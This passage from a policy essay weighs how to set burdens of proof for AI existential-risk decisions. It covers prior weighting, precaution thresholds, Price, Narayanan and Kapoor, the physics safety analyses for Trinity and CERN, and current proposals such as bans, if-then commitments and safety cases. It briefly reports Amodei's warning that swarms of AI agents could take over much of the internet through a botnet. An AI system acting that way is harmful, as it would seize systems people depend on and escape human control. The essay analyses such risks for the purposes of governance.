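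A forecaster who can't choose between the remaining priors can take a weighted average of them. Suppose someone puts 90 percent of the weight on the prior of 1 in 12,500 and 10 percent on the prior of 26 percent. The average is about 2.6 percent, nearly all of it from the higher prior. For the average to stay below 1 in 1,000, the higher prior's weight would have to be less than about 0.4 percent. A forecaster who sets a very heavy burden of proof must therefore be nearly certain that the reference classes with higher priors are wrong.

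Averaging is easy to abuse for the same reason. Someone who hopes to found the next Google could put a 10 percent weight on belonging to a class of exceptionally gifted founders, half of whom succeed, and claim at least a 5 percent chance of success. The weights need as much justification as the priors.

Davidson chose his initial weights by intuition, then adjusted them according to how well each prior had predicted the failures so far. Suppose someone in 1956 had given equal weight to Laplace's rule and to the version with N at 300. The probability of 70 years of failure was 1 in 71 under Laplace's rule and 81 percent under the other version. The Bayes factor is about 58, so Laplace's rule would now have less than 2 percent of the weight. With N at 3,000, the probability of the same failures was 98 percent, only 1.2 times as high as with N at 300. Seventy years of failure are therefore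 enough to discredit a prior that made almost immediate success likely, but they barely help to distinguish a prior that put AGI about 300 years away from one that put it 3,000 years away.

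## Who bears the burden when a decision cannot wait

Two forecasters who start from different priors can disagree for decades. A government considering a law on AI has to decide much sooner, and doing nothing is also a decision. But the government can decide without first settling the forecasters' argument, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire, because insurance costs little compared with a house.

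### When a precaution is worthwhile

Let p be the probability of a disaster, L the loss it would cause, s the share of that loss a precaution would prevent, and C the cost of the precaution. On average the precaution saves p × L × s, so it is worthwhile when:

p × L × s > C

Dividing both sides by L × s gives the probability above which it makes sense to act:

p > C ÷ (L × s)

Pandemics are an example with published figures. Normal Tech's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* quotes a 2019 report from a group convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank. The report warned of a disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5 percent of the world economy, and it estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person a year in most countries. At $2 for each of 8 billion people, the yearly cost C is $16 billion, while 5 percent of world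 output is about $5 trillion. If preparation would prevent a fifth of that loss, it is worthwhile when the yearly chance of such a pandemic is above 1.6 percent, or about once in 60 years.

That calculation counts only money. If a government also values each of 50 million lives at $1 million, the threshold falls to about 0.15 percent a year, or once in 700 years. Someone who expects such a pandemic once a century would refuse to pay on the first calculation but agree on the second.

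Stockpiling masks doesn't stop anyone from doing something useful, but slowing down AI might. The head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues for slowing down, yet also believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. The cost of a precaution therefore has to include the benefits forgone, B:

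p × L × s > C + B

Suppose, with made-up figures, that governments could delay the most advanced AI by a year, and that this would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people. If the risk is 1 percent, the delay saves 8 million lives on average. But about 60 million people die every year, and if the AI would have prevented a fifth of those deaths, the delay also leads to 12 million deaths, more than it prevents. The table shows how high the risk must be before the delay prevents more deaths than it causes, leaving out money.

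| Share of a year's deaths that AI would prevent | Lives lost by waiting | Threshold if waiting removes a tenth of the risk | Threshold if it removes a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 million | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| 20% | 12 million | 1.5% | 15% |
| 50% | 30 million | 3.8% | 38% |

These figures count only people alive now. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept a delay at a much lower probability of catastrophe. But a delay could increase the risk, for example by letting a less careful developer take the lead, and then no probability would justify it.

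The probability of catastrophe is little help by itself in deciding whether to act. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to picturing AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how developers build it and how societies govern it. Legislators need to know how much a particular law would change the risk, but most forecasters answer a different question.

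### How much evidence is enough

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid weighing the consequences of mistakes. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should want much better evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of making such a mistake inductive risk.

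The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should only report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. This is good advice for AI forecasters, since the people who use their forecasts differ in how probable an outcome must be before they act. But following it still requires some judgment, because a forecaster who reports 3 percent has had to decide when to stop checking that figure. Heather Douglas, who revived Rudner's argument, allows values to affect how much evidence people ask for, but not to replace evidence.

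In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, quotes Douglas's comparison of hospitals and courts. Emergency doctors treat many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is so dangerous. Criminal courts, by contrast, require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Price concludes that unequal harms from error justify unequal burdens of proof. His slogan, "big bang, low bar", means that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it must be before people can safely ignore it.

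His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its booster rockets fail. According to one of them, Roger Boisjoly, the managers wanted proof that the launch was unsafe, although the usual rule was that someone had to show it was safe. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a shuttle, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100.

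One objection to Price's principle is that nobody has reliable probabilities for AI. Price replies that the Challenger engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either, and that people who manage risks often have to use rough expert judgments when they must make a choice and have nothing better.

The other objection is Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and threatens to use magic powers to kill a trillion people if you refuse. You think the threat is almost certainly empty, but the stranger can always name a number large enough to make p × L exceed the value of your wallet. A principle that gives weight to tiny probabilities might therefore forbid almost anything. Price accepts that this worry is reasonable and would deal with it by relying on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. He also thinks it is irrelevant to AI, because leading researchers give probabilities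 that are far from tiny.

Price is persuasive about which risks deserve investigation, because investigating a risk usually takes few resources compared with what could be lost. His principle is less helpful for deciding whether to stop a technology, because the case for stopping it must be stronger the more benefits we would give up. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk of extinction. Nobody could show that AI meets this standard, or that a world without advanced AI would, since that world would still face the risks of nuclear war and engineered diseases.

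A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that talk of an AI doomsday distracts people from present harms and encourages investment in AI. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that such talk had caused the investment. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they offer the simpler explanation that ChatGPT both attracted the money and made people worry.

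### Estimates too unreliable for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, reject Price's answer about rough probabilities. In Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that forecasters have only three ways to persuade a sceptic, none of which works for extinction caused by AI. Past frequencies don't help, because nothing similar has happened. Calculation works for asteroids, since astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third way is personal judgment, and forecasters' judgments differ enormously.

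In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ran from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median superforecaster said 0.38 percent. Track records can't show who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of everything but never reports a figure below 1 percent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that this forecaster was worse than a perfect one.

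They also argue that governments owe people reasons for restricting their freedom, and should not restrict it because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, anyone who wants to restrict AI development because of a high estimate of existential risk must justify that estimate. Their follow-up in Normal Tech, *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, says that the estimates of 2026 are no more rigorous than earlier ones.

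Narayanan and Kapoor place the heavier burden on people who want restrictions, because a false alarm could take away people's freedom. Price is concerned that people could die if a warning is missed, and so places the burden on those who dismiss the danger. The threshold for acting depends on how harmful each mistake would be.

It also shows when disagreement about probabilities matters. If a measure is worthwhile whenever the risk by 2100 exceeds 0.1 percent, more than three-quarters of the AI experts in the tournament and over half of the superforecasters should support it, even if they disagree about the exact risk. At a threshold of 1 percent, most of the experts would support the measure, but about three-quarters of the superforecasters would not. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. But they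 add that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. As one reader pointed out, it is hard to be confident of that while insisting that nobody can estimate the risk.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests reporting ignorance separately from probability. Suppose you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. You might put the chance of rolling a star at 1 in 3, but the die could have anywhere from one to four stars. An expert who gives catastrophe a 25 percent probability might likewise have strong evidence on both sides or hardly any evidence at all. The estimate is a much better reason to fund research if there is hardly any evidence behind it. Officials would still have to decide how to treat what is unknown when they act before the research is done.

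Smaller disasters may provide some of the missing evidence. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI disasters that kill anywhere from a thousand people to a tenth of the world's population. The forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050. People can check the forecasts of smaller disasters, but a good record on those would be only indirect evidence about extinction, which might have different causes.

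In September 2026, Homeland Security News Wire published *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, which makes a more familiar demand. Amodei had warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. The essay's objection is that an outcome's severity is little evidence of its probability, and that almost any sacrifice seems tolerable when weighed against extinction. The first point is right. The second is a reason to estimate p and s carefully, but it doesn't show that p is small. Criminals have already built botnets of millions of computers, so Amodei's claim is extraordinary mainly in its scale and its date.

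### Two catastrophes that physicists ruled out

The same essay praises Manhattan Project scientists for properly checking that an atomic explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. In 1942 Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the air would lose energy faster than nuclear reactions could release it. The physicists went ahead with the Trinity test in 1945.

This example gives less support to the view that people who raise an alarm must prove it. The physicists took seriously the possibility that the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire without requiring anyone to show that it would. The people who wanted to explode the bomb did the work of showing that this would not happen.

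The scientists were not completely certain that a nuclear bomb could not ignite the atmosphere. A 1946 report by Konopinski, Edward Teller and Cloyd Marvin again found ignition very unlikely, but called for more work because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. Such calculations can be wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to produce an explosion of about 6 megatons, but it produced 15 because a form of lithium they had thought would stay inert took part in the reaction.

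Physicists at CERN faced a similar question before they started the Large Hadron Collider in 2008. Some theories allowed the collider to create microscopic black holes, and critics feared that one might grow and swallow the Earth. Most physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate at once, but no one had observed this. CERN's physicists pointed out that cosmic rays have struck the Earth with even more energy for billions of years. The critics answered that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly through the planet, whereas one from the collider might be slow enough to stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast ones. If such black holes were dangerous, these stars would not have survived as long as they have.

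In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg considered the chance that a safety argument is itself wrong:

chance of disaster = (chance if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (chance if the argument is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

Suppose physicists calculate a 1 in a billion risk of disaster, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument is seriously flawed. If the chance of disaster given a flaw is also 1 in 1,000, the total risk is about 1 in a million. Almost all of that risk comes from the possible flaw, so lowering the calculated figure would hardly help. A second argument that does not share the first one's assumptions would help much more, which is why the evidence from dense stars was valuable. Ord and his colleagues thought CERN's safety work was thorough but not infallible.

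An AI developer would have trouble meeting Price's limit of 1 in 10 million for the same reason. If the developer's safety argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flawed argument would have to be below 1 in 10,000. Physicists could at least argue from well-tested laws and from stars that have existed for billions of years, but nobody has comparable laws about what a superintelligent system would do.

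### Cowen and Alexander on radical uncertainty

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued that people should go ahead with AI because its long-term effects are so uncertain. He wrote that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, and that it was still good that people went ahead with fire. In his view, extinction is one distant possibility among many, and people who keep arguing about it become too pessimistic because it is easier to describe than the ways things might hold together.

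Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to argue from "we have no idea what will happen" to "so it will be fine". If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, the situation would be radically uncertain, but few people would find that reassuring.

Alexander considered several ways to repair Cowen's argument. One is that new technologies have never wiped out humanity, so the base rate is close to zero. But by his account, each more intelligent human species wiped out the one before it, which gives a base rate close to 100 percent. Another repair is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, so its chance is 1 percent. That works only if the outcomes are equally likely, and anyone can lower the figure by inventing more outcomes. Alexander put the risk at 33 percent and complained that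 Cowen gave no number.

Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty has a similar flaw. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent. But AI might cause extinction, a lesser disaster or neither, and these three outcomes cannot each have a 50 percent chance. The probability someone assigns depends on how they divide up the possibilities, just as it does when Cowen's defender counts a hundred of them.

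Cowen's argument is stronger if we read him as recommending a policy rather than estimating a probability. Societies that let people try new technologies have become far richer and healthier, although nobody could predict the details. This is evidence for generally going ahead with new technologies. But it comes entirely from technologies that left survivors to learn from the mistakes, so it is weakest for human extinction, the outcome Cowen and Alexander were arguing about.

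### Precautionary and proactionary principles

Some lawmakers want a default for cases in which nobody can estimate the probabilities well, and the precautionary principle provides one. Governments adopted its weak form in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This rules out demanding conclusive proof but leaves mostly open who bears the burden of proof. The Wingspread Statement of 1998, by a group of scientists and campaigners, goes further and places the burden on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity.

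Drug regulators already place the burden of proof on those who claim a drug is safe. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide, but very few in the United States.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form gives no guidance, because precautions carry risks too. Germany decided to close its nuclear power stations after the Fukushima accident of 2011 and burned more coal as a result. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Anyone applying the strong form strictly would have had to forbid both running the reactors and closing them.

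The philosopher Max More proposed the opposite default in 2004. Under his proactionary principle, people are free to innovate, and anyone who wants to restrict them bears the burden of proof. Supporters of a restriction must rely on scientific evidence rather than public fears, account for the benefits that would be lost, and keep the restriction in proportion to the danger.

More's principle corrects the neglect of forgone benefits, but it assumes that evidence of harm will arrive in time. Under his rule, Kelsey would have had to show that thalidomide was dangerous, and most of the evidence came from injured children. The people who bear the risk may also not be the ones who profit from it. These objections matter less when mistakes are small and easy to reverse. More's default suits phone apps well because a company can quickly withdraw a bad one, but nobody can withdraw an engineered virus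 once it has spread.

### The burden in current AI proposals

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published the most precautionary of the well-known AI proposals. Its signers, who include Geoffrey Hinton, want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. This puts the whole burden of proof on developers and sets a very high standard, since a sizeable minority of scientists could keep the ban in place. Such a standard may suit an irreversible step. But scientists may be unable to agree about the safety of a system that nobody is allowed to build, and the ban would then become permanent.

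Other proposals divide the burden of proof. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends if-then commitments, in which a company promises that if its models show some dangerous ability, it will add particular safeguards. Someone first has to find evidence of the ability, and the company then has to show that its safeguards are good enough. Karnofsky admits that early commitments are vague and poorly justified, but thinks waiting for mature research could take decades.

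A safety case requires more of the developer, who must present a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long had to write safety cases. An AI developer might argue that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it can be trusted. The developer has the burden of persuasion, but the outcome also depends on who judges the case and how strict they are. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) criticizes the use of safety engineering vocabulary to justify claims about AI that nobody can verify, a practice it calls safety co-option.

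Amodei's position now places more of the burden on developers. He used to favour laws that mainly required companies to disclose information, because the risks were not yet clear enough for precise rules. In an earlier essay quoted by Lawfare, he said the search for evidence of danger must be honest enough to "also turn up evidence of a lack of danger". By June 2026 he thought the evidence of AI's power and risks had become undeniable, above all because of what Claude Mythos Preview could do in cybersecurity. He proposed compulsory testing by outsiders and a government agency with the power to block or withdraw models, much as aircraft need approval before they fly, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

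In September an Anthropic co-founder called for companies to slow down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company, common standards among companies in democratic countries, and eventually an agreement that includes authoritarian countries. He believed that even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. In November he raised the possibility of waiting 60 to 90 days before letting a powerful new model help build its successor. A fixed wait applies whether or not anyone has found a danger, so nobody has to prove there is one, but it also delays safe models as long as dangerous ones.

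Some critics think this asks too little of developers. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Congressman Greg Casar, who has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to permanently ban superintelligent AI. Amodei opposes a ban or a pause because authoritarian states might build AI first, because of AI's benefits, and because he believes it can be built safely. The blogger Zvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this last belief without explaining it and should make a much better safety case. Zvi also expects companies could produce the proposed risk reports without taking them seriously.

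Others think the proposals go too far or serve the wrong people. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that a Chinese state newspaper called it an attempt to preserve American dominance. Alberto Toscano's essay *The Superintelligence Racket* (nuclear-news, 2026) treats the warnings as a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that favour the companies already in the lead. Anthropic went public in November at a value of about $2 trillion, so it has a great deal to gain from favourable rules.

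Breakthrough Journal notes that people take the developers' warnings as proof either that the danger is real or that the companies want to spend less on their race. If developers would issue these warnings in both cases, the warnings have a Bayes factor close to 1 and are weak evidence for either explanation. The developers' motives matter more for designing the rules, because a company with an interest in the result should not judge its own safety case.

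Independent evaluators are easier to justify than a ban or a long delay because they cost little, delay few benefits and produce evidence for later decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised them employee-level access. According to Zvi, neither company has fully provided it, partly to protect trade secrets.
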